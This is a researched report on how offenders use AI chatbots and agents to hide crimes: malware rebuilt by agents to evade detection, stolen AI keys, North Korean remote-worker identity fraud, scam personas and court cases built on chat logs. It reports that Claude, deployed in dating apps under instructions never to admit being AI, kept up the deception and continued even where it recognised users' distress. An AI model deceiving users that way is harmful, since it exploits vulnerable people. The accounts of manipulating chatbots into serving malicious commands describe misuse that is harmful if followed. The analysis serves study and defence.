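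They also worked fast, in one case going from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An intruder that fast has less need to stay hidden for weeks, and defenders may not learn of the theft until the extortion demand arrives. The affiliates were inconsistent at hiding their own activity. The man with the Android apps exposed the address of one of his servers and several of the access codes for his Telegram bots.

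During these break-ins, the affiliates also stole their victims' AI keys, and they used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Like the hijacked keys sold on forums, these keys can hide an attacker from the AI company, but they don't make the attack harder for the next victim to detect.

A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report made AI companies his main target. He had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. He then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, and his software switched to the stolen keys as soon as it had them. He tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

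In the most recent criminal cases Google has reported, attackers also exploit trust in other people's systems. Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, investigated a break-in from the second quarter of 2026 by someone who was probably after money. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and had AI agents plan, build and run a campaign from there. The campaign collected thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours.

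The campaign's traffic came from the victim's own legitimate internet addresses, and the agents switched between addresses without the attacker's involvement. Both features could have helped it escape notice, but neither needs a language model, since criminals have long attacked from hijacked servers and a simple script can change addresses. The agents probably helped most by fixing problems as they arose, so the attacker didn't have to.

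Other criminals have used AI companies' good reputations to get malware onto Macs and Windows computers. Google first saw this in December 2025. The attackers got chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to present a harmful command as part of the solution to a common computer problem, then advertised public links to the conversations. The misleading advice was on a trusted website, and victims ran the command themselves, which may be harder for security software to block than a suspicious download. Some of the Mac users unknowingly installed an infostealer called ATOMIC.

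In May 2026 Google reported its first known case of criminals using AI to help find a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers. Google inferred that AI was involved from the style of the criminals' code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the flaw on a large scale, but Google warned the tool's developers and may have stopped them in time. The flaw would have got them past a login page rather than an antivirus program, but the advantage is similar because defenders have no signature for a flaw they don't know about.

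The most advanced case of evasion in Anthropic's September report involves a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it, and then prepared it for use. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of its malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so they wouldn't get new malware signatures. In July 2026, Microsoft had described the group's method of infecting hotel guests' devices, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

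This automates the trial and error that the extortionist of 2025 went through by hand. Somebody used to have to redo the malware each time defenders wrote a signature for it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can now, "at least in theory", do so faster than defenders can respond. It doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware or how long each version lasted on victims' computers. Products that watch behaviour may also still catch a file that passes a scan. But criminals already have coding agents and ways to test malware, so some will probably build something similar.

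For now, the automated attack tools Google has examined are fairly conspicuous. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a Spanish-language news story about Google's next quarterly report, describes the first tool Google had seen that finds and exploits software flaws without human involvement. Its operator, whom the story doesn't identify, had left it on an exposed server. Several other attackers were adapting free security-testing tools. Google says these tools are designed more for speed than stealth and leave recognisable traces, which makes them easier to detect, but it expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

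## How have fraud networks used chatbots to hide who they are?

A fraudster who has spent three months persuading an employer or a lonely stranger that he is someone else can't easily start again under a new name, whereas a malware writer can rebuild a file once a scanner recognises it. The fraudster's English has to fit the person he claims to be and sound the same every day. His life story has to stay consistent when someone asks about it again. He also has to seem to be in the right country, which affects when he writes and what he can show on a video call. A contradiction in any of these can end the fraud and give investigators a lead.

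Chatbots can help fraudsters with the written parts of a false identity. In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have published, fraudsters used them to invent personas, translate for those personas and explain away their odd behaviour. Faces, addresses and bank accounts mostly came from elsewhere.

### How the North Korean scheme works

North Korea's government raises money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. US officials say this evades sanctions and helps pay for nuclear weapons. That makes it a state revenue scheme rather than an ordinary criminal business, although US prosecutors bring fraud charges against the people who help with it. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that such schemes have earned millions over the last eight years, so they began well before ChatGPT.

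Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes one of the larger cases. From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and their associates got overseas workers jobs at more than 100 US companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. When a company sent its new employee a laptop, an American host set it up at home and attached equipment that let the worker control it from abroad, so the worker seemed to be logging in from the United States. A home with a collection of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

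The two men also set up shell companies, which had no staff or business of their own, to make the workers appear to belong to real American firms. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that others in the group used background-check companies to find people whose identities were worth stealing. Both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communications) and money laundering, and a Boston court sentenced one to nine years and the other to more than seven. Neither article mentions AI, and the deception can be explained without it.

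The claims in a newer case are still accusations. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of two Americans whom it accuses of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that 14 people were charged in all, and presents the charges as part of the same operation as a series of raids in Texas. Greig is more cautious, because the department didn't answer when asked whether the charges and the raids were connected. The raids covered more than 40 homes and turned up 187 laptops and other devices.

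### What the chatbots added

OpenAI has published two case studies that seem to show the other end of this scheme. The first, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), covers dozens of accounts that the company banned. The second, also titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025), covers later campaigns and divides the users into a core group and the contractors who apparently worked for it. OpenAI couldn't establish any user's nationality or location in either case. It connected the users to North Korea because they behaved like the workers whom other companies and governments had described.

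In its August 2025 report, Anthropic more firmly attributed a similar set of accounts to North Korean operatives. It found the accounts by following up public reporting and information other organisations shared privately. It didn't publish the evidence for the attribution and described the number of accounts only as "large".

The table combines these cases with the US prosecutions. They may have involved different people, so the table shows how the work is divided in general rather than in any one operation.

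| Part of the false identity | What users asked a chatbot for | What people or hardware supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Adverts for people willing to lend their identities | Stolen or borrowed identities |
| Work history | Résumés, cover letters, online profiles, invented referees | Internet phone lines that appeared to be in the US |
| Interview | Answers to technical and personal questions | Someone to attend and speak |
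| Daily work | Code, messages to colleagues, excuses | A worker at the other end of the connection |
| Location | Advice on making a laptop appear to be in the US, and adverts for hosts | American homes and remote-control equipment |
| Pay | Contractors' messages asking about their own payments | Shell companies and their bank accounts |

The job applications show most clearly how AI can keep a false biography consistent. In the February case, users tailored each résumé to a particular vacancy, then invented other people to recommend the applicant and serve as references. By June, the core group was trying to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions, lists of skills and profiles of its invented people. Some of the people posing as applicants appeared to be in Africa. A written profile probably makes it easier for several people to play the same applicant, since each can give the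 profile to a chatbot and get matching answers.

In interviews, users had ChatGPT suggest answers based on the résumé they had submitted. OpenAI didn't see them use its speech tools in the February case, so presumably a person still did the talking, perhaps with help from other kinds of AI. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that North Korean groups increasingly use software to disguise their accents and to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. These tools aren't language models, and ITPro describes their use as a general trend rather than as evidence against the two men in its headline.

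About 80 percent of the chatbot use that Anthropic measured was consistent with someone who had already been hired and was doing the job. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of use, general programming 26 percent, preparing for interviews 10 percent and work on servers 3 percent. Anthropic gives no separate figure for inventing people or for writing to colleagues. Plenty of honest programmers would have similar records, so the percentages are better evidence of how the workers kept their jobs than of how they hid their identities. The two are hard to separate in this fraud, though, because an engineer who can't write code will soon attract questions about who he is.

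Some requests come closer to concealment. Users in OpenAI's February case wanted cover stories for avoiding video calls, working at strange hours and logging in from countries where the employer hadn't authorised access. A laptop in an American home doesn't solve these problems, because the worker still lives in another time zone, doesn't look like the person he claims to be and sometimes logs in from the wrong country. A chatbot can offer a plausible excuse in good English within seconds. OpenAI doesn't know which excuses the workers used or whether any manager believed them.

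The June users also asked about hiding their location. They wanted to make company laptops appear to be in the US and to avoid the security software on them, and they researched products for remote access and for feeding other video into a live call. OpenAI describes what these products could do if they worked, but doesn't say how good ChatGPT's advice was. The Wang case suggests the advice wasn't essential, since the hosts in that case had solved the main problem with ordinary hardware. ChatGPT may have helped more by writing adverts to recruit hosts, because the scheme can't grow without more hosts.

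Good writing also doesn't help a user whose internet connection reveals who he is. Anthropic describes another North Korean group, which poses as recruiters to infect software developers' computers. In October 2024, the group opened four Claude accounts from internet addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending Claude a prompt.

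### Could the workers have managed without AI?

Anthropic argues that AI has changed who can take part in North Korea's IT worker scheme. North Korea used to train these workers for years at leading universities, which limited how many it could send out. The workers Anthropic found using Claude didn't seem able to write basic code or a professional email without it. If that is right, AI has removed the limit, and a worker may be able to hold several jobs at once.

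Anthropic published simulated questions that it wrote to resemble the users' real ones. In them, someone asks which country a university is in, requests an example of an Australian phone number, and doesn't understand a smiley in a colleague's message. A person who didn't know these things would have had trouble passing as an Australian engineer without help.

The users who rely on Claude most also leave the most evidence that they do. A well-trained North Korean programmer who asks two questions a week would look like any other customer, and Anthropic might never find him. Anthropic also can't see what employers thought of the work. Its statement that the workers hold jobs at large American companies comes from public reporting, not from the chats. The earlier prosecutions show that the scheme worked before chatbots were widely available, so AI probably allowed it to use more workers, or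 less capable ones. None of these sources includes a count of those additional workers.

OpenAI points out that the users also exposed themselves by building ChatGPT into each step of the process, because the company could then watch each step and pass on what it learned to other companies and the authorities.

### Invented experts and staged conversations

Unlike most employers, a man who meets a woman on Telegram usually doesn't check her documents, so a romance or investment fraud relies more on written messages to make the false identity believable.

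OpenAI's October 2025 report describes scam networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company had disrupted over the previous three months. Most of their requests were simple, and translation was among the most common. One Cambodian operation also had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts and trading firm employees. Its workers then asked it to write social media messages in those characters' voices. They also pasted in what appeared to be replies from real targets and had ChatGPT continue the conversation in character.

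A scam centre's employees work in shifts, or leave, and may speak little English, but a target expects to hear from the same person each day. Given the biography and earlier messages, a chatbot can keep the facts and tone fairly steady whoever is at the keyboard. OpenAI doesn't report how long these characters lasted or how often targets noticed a mistake.

A second Cambodian network faked group discussions among investors. It sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups with names like that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined soon saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written the entire conversation in Chinese and used a chatbot to translate it in a single block. The evidence is better than in most of OpenAI's scam cases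 because one of the text messages reached an OpenAI investigator, who could compare what arrived on the phone with what the scammers had typed.

WhatsApp later banned the groups. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, much as the remote workers had asked for excuses to give their managers.

The Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT how to hide its location, how to target advertisements at wealthy people in Latin America, and how to avoid restrictions on social media. OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT answered the question about location. To avoid the restrictions, the operators had ChatGPT compare their advertisements with a platform's published rules, as a careful legitimate advertiser would.

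### Removing the signs of machine writing

At least one Cambodian network tried to hide that its messages were AI-written by removing em dashes, the long dashes that many readers had come to associate with chatbots. It told ChatGPT to leave them out or apparently deleted them by hand. OpenAI thinks the scammers were reacting either to public discussion of em dashes or to earlier bans.

Leaving out em dashes fools only readers who treat them as a sign of chatbot writing. They were never a very good sign, since many people use them and a chatbot can easily avoid them. Still, the scammer needs only one sentence to tell the chatbot to leave them out, so the trick doesn't have to help much to be worth using.

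In a similar example, one of those Anthropic simulated from the North Korean case, the user wants a summary of his career in simple English, without the vocabulary that people associate with AI. He may have wanted to hide the AI's involvement, to have words he could understand and repeat in an interview, or both. Either would help him keep up his false identity, but only the first is about disguising AI. Romance scammers, by contrast, often need better English than their own. Anthropic thought that AI gave it to them, but offered no data on how victims responded.

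### Personas on a larger scale

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two frauds that very likely originated in Cambodia. One used a fake dating service to target young Indonesian men. OpenAI calls it semi-automated. The target first chatted with an automated chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers using ChatGPT took over, alongside more automation, and later a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI estimates, mostly from what the scammers themselves typed, that the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

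The network divided the work among several characters, which avoided some of the difficulty of keeping one character consistent. Each character had a limited job and a reason to pass the victim on. When a victim could pay no more, the scammers blocked him and closed the case.

The other operation posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and a unit of the FBI, and had ChatGPT produce fake registration records for lawyers and a New York bar association card. It also produced confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from asking anyone else for help.

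These documents might convince a frightened person who sees nothing else, but a little checking would expose them. The firms' street addresses didn't seem to exist, OpenAI found no sign of state licences, and the scammers sometimes used the same "lawyer" at several firms. ChatGPT couldn't add names to the bar's own records, so checking those records would show that a membership card was fake. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings. The scammers claimed to have taken thousands of dollars from individual victims, but OpenAI couldn't verify the amounts.

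The best numbers come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic observed the traffic itself, so these figures are much more reliable than a scammer's claims about his income.

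The operators still needed people, and about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who took live video calls and followed users on social media, mainly to convince suspicious users that the app was genuine. The AI characters had instructions never to admit they were AI and to deflect requests for calls or photographs. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Users of the underground forums also described running bots that pass as human, but few described anything this organised.

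Claude stayed in character in almost all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed how the apps made money. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued.

Smaller operators can rent something similar. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Telegram bot for romance scammers that offered several companies' models and recommended Claude for its emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them defrauded anyone. The same report describes a service, built partly with Claude, that sold synthetic identities. It's unclear what Claude contributed to the identities, because the description of the techniques is identical to the one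 for a stolen-card shop two pages earlier, apparently through an editing mistake.

Some of the people behind these invented characters may be victims too. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, a summary by the security company Bitdefender of another case from Southeast Asia, mentions signs that people in some of the compounds were trafficked and forced to commit crimes.

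### Moving the money

Fraudsters also have to collect the money without revealing who they are, and there is very little evidence that chatbots have helped them do that. None of OpenAI's employment and scam cases from 2025 and February 2026, or Anthropic's cases about remote workers, romance scams and dating apps, clearly shows someone using a model to plan how to launder money.

OpenAI doesn't describe ChatGPT helping these networks hide where victims' money went after they paid. It does say that the scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for "managing financial accounts", along with work schedules and dormitory places, and that the fake dating service had it analyse accounts. Both sound like bookkeeping, which a legal business would also need. The dating service took payment by bank transfer and digital wallet, and the false lawyers asked for cryptocurrency.

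In the Wang case, the fraudsters laundered money through shell companies and bank accounts. American employers paid the shell companies, which made the payments look like normal business, and much of the money then went to associates overseas. In another of the prosecutions, the stolen identity hid the worker's income as well as the worker, because employers reported most of the wages to the tax authorities under the name of the American whose identity had been stolen.

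Two of Anthropic's cases involve hiding payments from companies rather than from the police. One studio's dating apps could send users' payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide this while Apple or Google reviewed an app. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude to maintain a shop for stolen cards, including features that kept its card checks from attracting attention.

Other sources add little. Europol mentioned AI only briefly in its account of laundering, and researchers found only five references to AI on Dread's laundering board. AI companies would also struggle to notice their models being used for laundering, because they can't see the money moving through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

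The closest match in these reports involves goods rather than money. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses. The manager had Claude find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, draft enquiries that disguised the final customer, and calculate the cost of shipping through other countries. Like money laundering, this separates a transaction from the person behind it. The disguise had an obvious weakness, because the enquiries asked for delivery to Russia. Anthropic still considers this kind of activity particularly hard to identify, because a request for a price or a list of suppliers looks ordinary.

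## What do court records show about asking chatbots how to hide a crime?

Court records also describe individuals who, unlike the fraud networks, had no apparent organisation behind them, and who asked ChatGPT questions that prosecutors connect to hiding a crime. Three such cases from 2025 and 2026 are fairly well documented: an arson in California and alleged murders in Florida and Tennessee. After an explosion in Las Vegas, police also described a suspect's chats, but he had mostly asked about carrying out the attack.

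### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, killed himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Six days later, the city's police chief said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). Livelsberger had asked about explosives and what would set them off.

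The man who exploded a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel questioned ChatGPT the day before he rented the vehicle, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). He asked the questions over about an hour, and some of the answers were crucial to his planning, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. AP's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that police also had his laptop, phone and watch, so the chats may have come from one of those.

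Livelsberger asked which laws he would need to get around to obtain his materials, according to officials cited in NBC News' *Driver in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used ChatGPT to plan blast*. This was the closest he came to asking about concealment, and it concerned buying things without being stopped. He died at the scene, so he had little reason to ask how to avoid arrest afterwards. His death also means there will be no trial at which a defence lawyer could challenge what police said about the chats.

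### The Palisades fire

Two juries have heard about a question Jonathan Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT. Just after midnight on 1 January 2025, a fire started on a hillside above Los Angeles. Rinderknecht, who was driving for Uber that night, was there when it started. Firefighters seemed to have put it out, but prosecutors say it smouldered underground and broke out again six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people.

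ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), which includes a sworn statement by an agent of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, gives a timeline. A camera first recorded the fire at 12:12:01 a.m. Thirty seconds later Rinderknecht tried to call the emergency services, but the call failed, probably because he had no signal. He got through at about 12:17. During that call he asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault for a fire caused by their cigarettes, and ChatGPT answered yes and explained why. He also recorded his phone's screen for three minutes, capturing his attempts to call and the question.

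The agent thought Rinderknecht wanted to preserve evidence of himself trying to help and to "create evidence regarding a more innocent explanation" for the fire. Prosecutors similarly argued at his second trial that the question and the repeated emergency calls were part of an alibi he was building, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

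If they are right, Rinderknecht wanted a dated record of a worried smoker's question, not advice, so ChatGPT's answer made no difference to the plan. Most people who ask a chatbot about hiding a crime would prefer that no record existed, but this use depends on having one. A text message to a friend or a Google search would also have provided it.

Another, innocent reading is that he had been smoking near dry vegetation and panicked. He gave investigators conflicting statements about whether he had smoked on the hill that night. They ruled out a cigarette as the cause because of the weather and because the fire grew too quickly. The screen recording fits less well with panic, although a man whose emergency calls kept failing might want proof that he had made them.

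At the first trial, in June 2026, jurors deadlocked 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. Prosecutors had shown them many of the defendant's other ChatGPT conversations, including one where he generated a picture of a burning city and one where he asked why he was always angry. Thubron (2026), in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, reports that one juror thought the logs proved nothing. She talked to the chatbot all the time and was annoyed that prosecutors treated the same habit as a character flaw in him.

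In the retrial, prosecutors relied more on location data and fire experts than on Rinderknecht's anger at the rich. He had told investigators that he first saw the fire from near the bottom of the trail, but his phone placed him about 30 feet from the flames as they began to spread, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*. His lawyer argued that nobody had seen him light the fire, and that investigators asked for laboratory tests of whether a lighter could have started it only after they had charged him.

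The second jury convicted him on both counts on 20 November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction*, 2026). He faces between 5 and 40 years in prison, and the judge set sentencing for 17 March 2027. The verdict means the jurors believed he started the fire, but they could have concluded that from the location data without accepting the prosecution's explanation of the ChatGPT question.

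### Two murder cases

The Florida case has the most direct questions about concealment. Prosecutors accuse Hisham Abugharbieh, 26, of murdering his roommate, Zamil Limon, and Limon's girlfriend, Nahida Bristy. Both were doctoral students at the University of South Florida, and they disappeared on 16 April 2026. Three days earlier, Abugharbieh allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. According to an affidavit described in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026), ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and Abugharbieh then asked how anyone would find out.

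He allegedly asked more questions over the next ten days. Before the students disappeared, he asked whether a car's identification number could be changed. Afterwards, he asked whether his neighbours would hear his gun and what officials mean when they call a missing adult endangered, according to AP's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026). Thubron's *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also asked whether Apple would know who an iPhone's new user was.

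These are basic questions, and the reply Levenson reports gave a warning rather than a method. Police began to suspect Abugharbieh soon after the students went missing, so the chats seem to have strengthened a case investigators were already building. In late April 2026 a judge ordered him held without bond on two counts of first-degree murder. The allegations are unproven.

The Tennessee case depends more on when the suspect asked his questions. On 5 February 2026, first responders found Gabriella Perpetuo dead at a house near Chattanooga. Her boyfriend, the former American football player Darron Lee, had called emergency services. At a hearing in March, prosecutors showed ChatGPT conversations that began the day before she was found. AP reports that Lee asked what to do about her injuries and what the signs of a fall are, and that he did not admit any wrongdoing in his messages.

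A prosecutor told the court that Lee had used ChatGPT "as a legal adviser, as a defense attorney", according to Law & Crime's *'Meh, ice it.'*. On this account, he was preparing a story for the police when he should have been calling an ambulance. But a frightened person who really had found someone injured after a fall might ask similar questions. To tell which happened, we also need the medical evidence and the timing of the injuries.

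Lee was initially charged with murder and with tampering with or fabricating evidence. Cleveland Star's *Ex-LB Darron Lee indicted on first-degree murder in girlfriend's death* reports that a grand jury indicted him for first-degree murder in June 2026, and that prosecutors dropped the tampering charge to concentrate on the killing. The tampering charge was the one most directly about concealment, but prosecutors could still use the chats to argue that he knew what he had done. The murder charge has not been proven.

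### What the questions are worth as evidence

The three cases suggest that people with no apparent connection to criminal forums ask ordinary chatbots how to hide a crime. None of the accounts involves a criminal model or a jailbreak. The suspects seem to have been much less cautious than the forum users who avoided chatbots for fear of being caught. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and cybersecurity expert whom Levenson interviewed, thinks suspects assume their chats will stay confidential and so ask "very straightforward, very direct questions".

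In the United States, a conversation with a chatbot doesn't have the legal protection of one with a lawyer or doctor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called this a "huge issue" and said that a court could require the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations. Asking ChatGPT for legal advice may therefore create evidence that asking a lawyer would not.

We can't estimate from these cases how many people ask such questions, or how many of those people police never find. The cases also come from news coverage of deaths and a disastrous fire. An embezzler who asked a chatbot how to explain a suspicious payment probably wouldn't make national news, so we can infer very little about fraud from the lack of a fraud case here.

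The questions can also look more sinister in hindsight than they did at the time. Investigators reviewed thousands of Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT, which he used several times a week as a kind of diary, according to América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado*. Anyone who writes that much is likely to have written something that sounds bad after a disaster. He generated the picture of a fire almost six months before the real one. The cigarette question is stronger evidence because he typed it within minutes of the fire starting, while he was reporting the fire.

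Early court documents need particular caution. The ATF agent's statement was meant only to show probable cause, the fairly low standard for an arrest, and the agent wrote that it didn't include everything known about the investigation. It gave the prosecution's interpretation of the question before the defence could respond.

### How investigators get the chats

Police can get a suspect's chats by searching his phone or computer. Rinderknecht's screen recording was on his iPhone, and the records at his first trial came from his phone as well as from OpenAI and other companies. In Lee's case, Particle.news' *Grand Jury to Weigh Case Against Ex-NFL Player Darron Lee*, a brief news summary, attributes the messages to a forensic extraction of his phone. Police may find chats on a device even if the AI company never knew that the suspect was under investigation. Searching the device is also the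 main way to get chats with a model he ran on his own computer.

Police can also request chatbot records from the provider. With a subpoena, they can obtain details such as a user's name, email address and payment information, but they need something like a search warrant to obtain the text of the chats, according to OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*, which covers the second half of 2025. OpenAI told reporters that it had answered standard law-enforcement requests about Rinderknecht, according to Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025).

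The best-documented warrant comes from a federal investigation in Maine. It was unusual because agents already knew about some prompts and wanted to identify the person who had typed them. Homeland Security Investigations was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and described particular prompts and answers. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) explains that this gave the government a reason to ask OpenAI for the user's identity.

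Lawyers call this a reverse warrant because investigators start with what someone wrote and seek the person's identity. With an ordinary warrant, they name a suspect's account and seek its contents. Stanford CIS (2026) describes how the FBI used an ordinary warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Forbes called the Maine warrant the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, but others may still be under seal, as the Maine warrant was until shortly before Forbes reported on it.

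Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the administrator's prompts seem to have had nothing to do with his alleged crimes. An offender who has hidden his websites well can therefore still risk being identified if he tells someone else enough about a harmless chat. The government has since arrested a suspect, although other leads in a long investigation may have helped identify him.

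Government requests for user content are still rare compared with ChatGPT's use. OpenAI reported fewer than 100 in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million users. That total is a poor measure of how often offenders ask about concealment, because the requests can concern any kind of crime and the count excludes US national security requests and chats that police took from a device.

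Finally, a company can contact the police itself. OpenAI says it shared information with law enforcement, on its own initiative, about Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over discussions of gun violence but decided not to tell the police, although alarmed employees urged it to.

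Both of those cases concerned violence, which a company has more reason to report than a question about hiding something. Abugharbieh's case involved violence and concealment. Three days before the students disappeared, ChatGPT told him that his question sounded dangerous. On 28 April, after prosecutors had made the chats public, OpenAI said it was looking into the reports. That statement suggests the exchange hadn't led to a referral, although the company may have been unwilling to discuss one.

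## Did the help make offenders harder to catch?

The suspects in the court cases gave prosecutors evidence by asking ChatGPT for help, so a chatbot can make an offender either easier or harder to catch. To find out which happens more often, we would have to compare how long offenders stay hidden when they use a chatbot with how long the same people would stay hidden using only search engines, forums, ready-made tools and accomplices.

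Comparing offenders who used a language model with people who had no help would make the model look far more useful than it was, because offenders often have good alternatives. The security company CrowdStrike found that 82 percent of attacks in 2025 involved no malware, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay Bulletin* (2026). Many intruders used legitimate logins instead, so they had little use for a chatbot's advice on disguising malware.

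"Catching" an offender can mean that an antivirus program flags a file, a researcher works out that two attacks came from the same group, or the police arrest somebody. Help in avoiding one of these may not help in avoiding the others. Rewritten malware can pass an antivirus scan and still send stolen files to a server that police can trace.

### Has anyone made the comparison?

Researchers have made this kind of comparison when testing whether chatbots help people with work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several experiments, some of which compared people who had a model and the web with people who had only the web. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which wasn't statistically significant after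 correction. In a 2026 study of 57 novices, newer models made answers about four times as accurate.

A laboratory trial by Anthropic found no evidence of any benefit, though with only eight participants it could easily have missed a benefit. Still, better answers on paper may not lead to better results in practice. Similarly, advice on avoiding detection may not make offenders harder to catch.

I know of no published experiment of this kind on concealment, and one would be hard to run because researchers can't ask volunteers to commit fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) instead scores how much usable help models give in simulated criminal conversations. The scores don't measure whether that help would make an offender harder to catch.

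*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does compare attackers who have AI with a baseline, though it uses modelled attacks instead of observed ones. One of its measures is the change in the total number of attacks:

$$\text{Volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attempts per attacker with AI} \times \text{attackers with AI}}{\text{attempts per attacker at baseline} \times \text{attackers at baseline}}$$

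A similar ratio for concealment would divide an offender's chance of being caught when using a model by the chance without one. The two ratios affect each other. Suppose each attempted fraud has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the fraudster. His chance of being exposed is about 40 percent after 50 attempts and about 63 percent after 100. If a chatbot doubles his attempts from 50 to 100, it must also halve the risk of each one to keep his overall risk about the same.

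Published criminal cases hardly ever include a comparison with what would have happened without a language model. OpenAI came close when it judged that a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user who wrote malware could have found the same help in public sources. But its investigators couldn't observe how soon anyone would have detected his malware if he had written it without ChatGPT.

### The case for small effects

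Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, made the same judgement about all the cases in the company's October 2025 report. He told reporters that OpenAI had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. He thought AI could help bad actors "at the margins". His colleague Ben Nimmo said they were using new tools to do the same things as before, but added that AI evolves quickly.

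Flossman's team had read the users' conversations, which few other people can do. But a gain in efficiency can also make someone harder to catch, for instance by helping a malware writer stay ahead of antivirus updates. Any such effect would appear outside OpenAI's platform, where the company can't verify what users do.

Calcalist's article on one of OpenAI's 2024 reports, *Hackers turn to AI for cyber attacks, but unwittingly reveal their plans*, points out that OpenAI benefits from portraying its models as safe and its monitoring as effective.

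ReliaQuest, a security company with a different commercial interest, partly agrees with Flossman. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* reports that the company doesn't think AI has fundamentally changed how intrusions work, but does think it has made them harder to spot, citing padded code, more fluent messages and more convincing fake job applicants. These reasons are plausible, but the article gives no detection rates.

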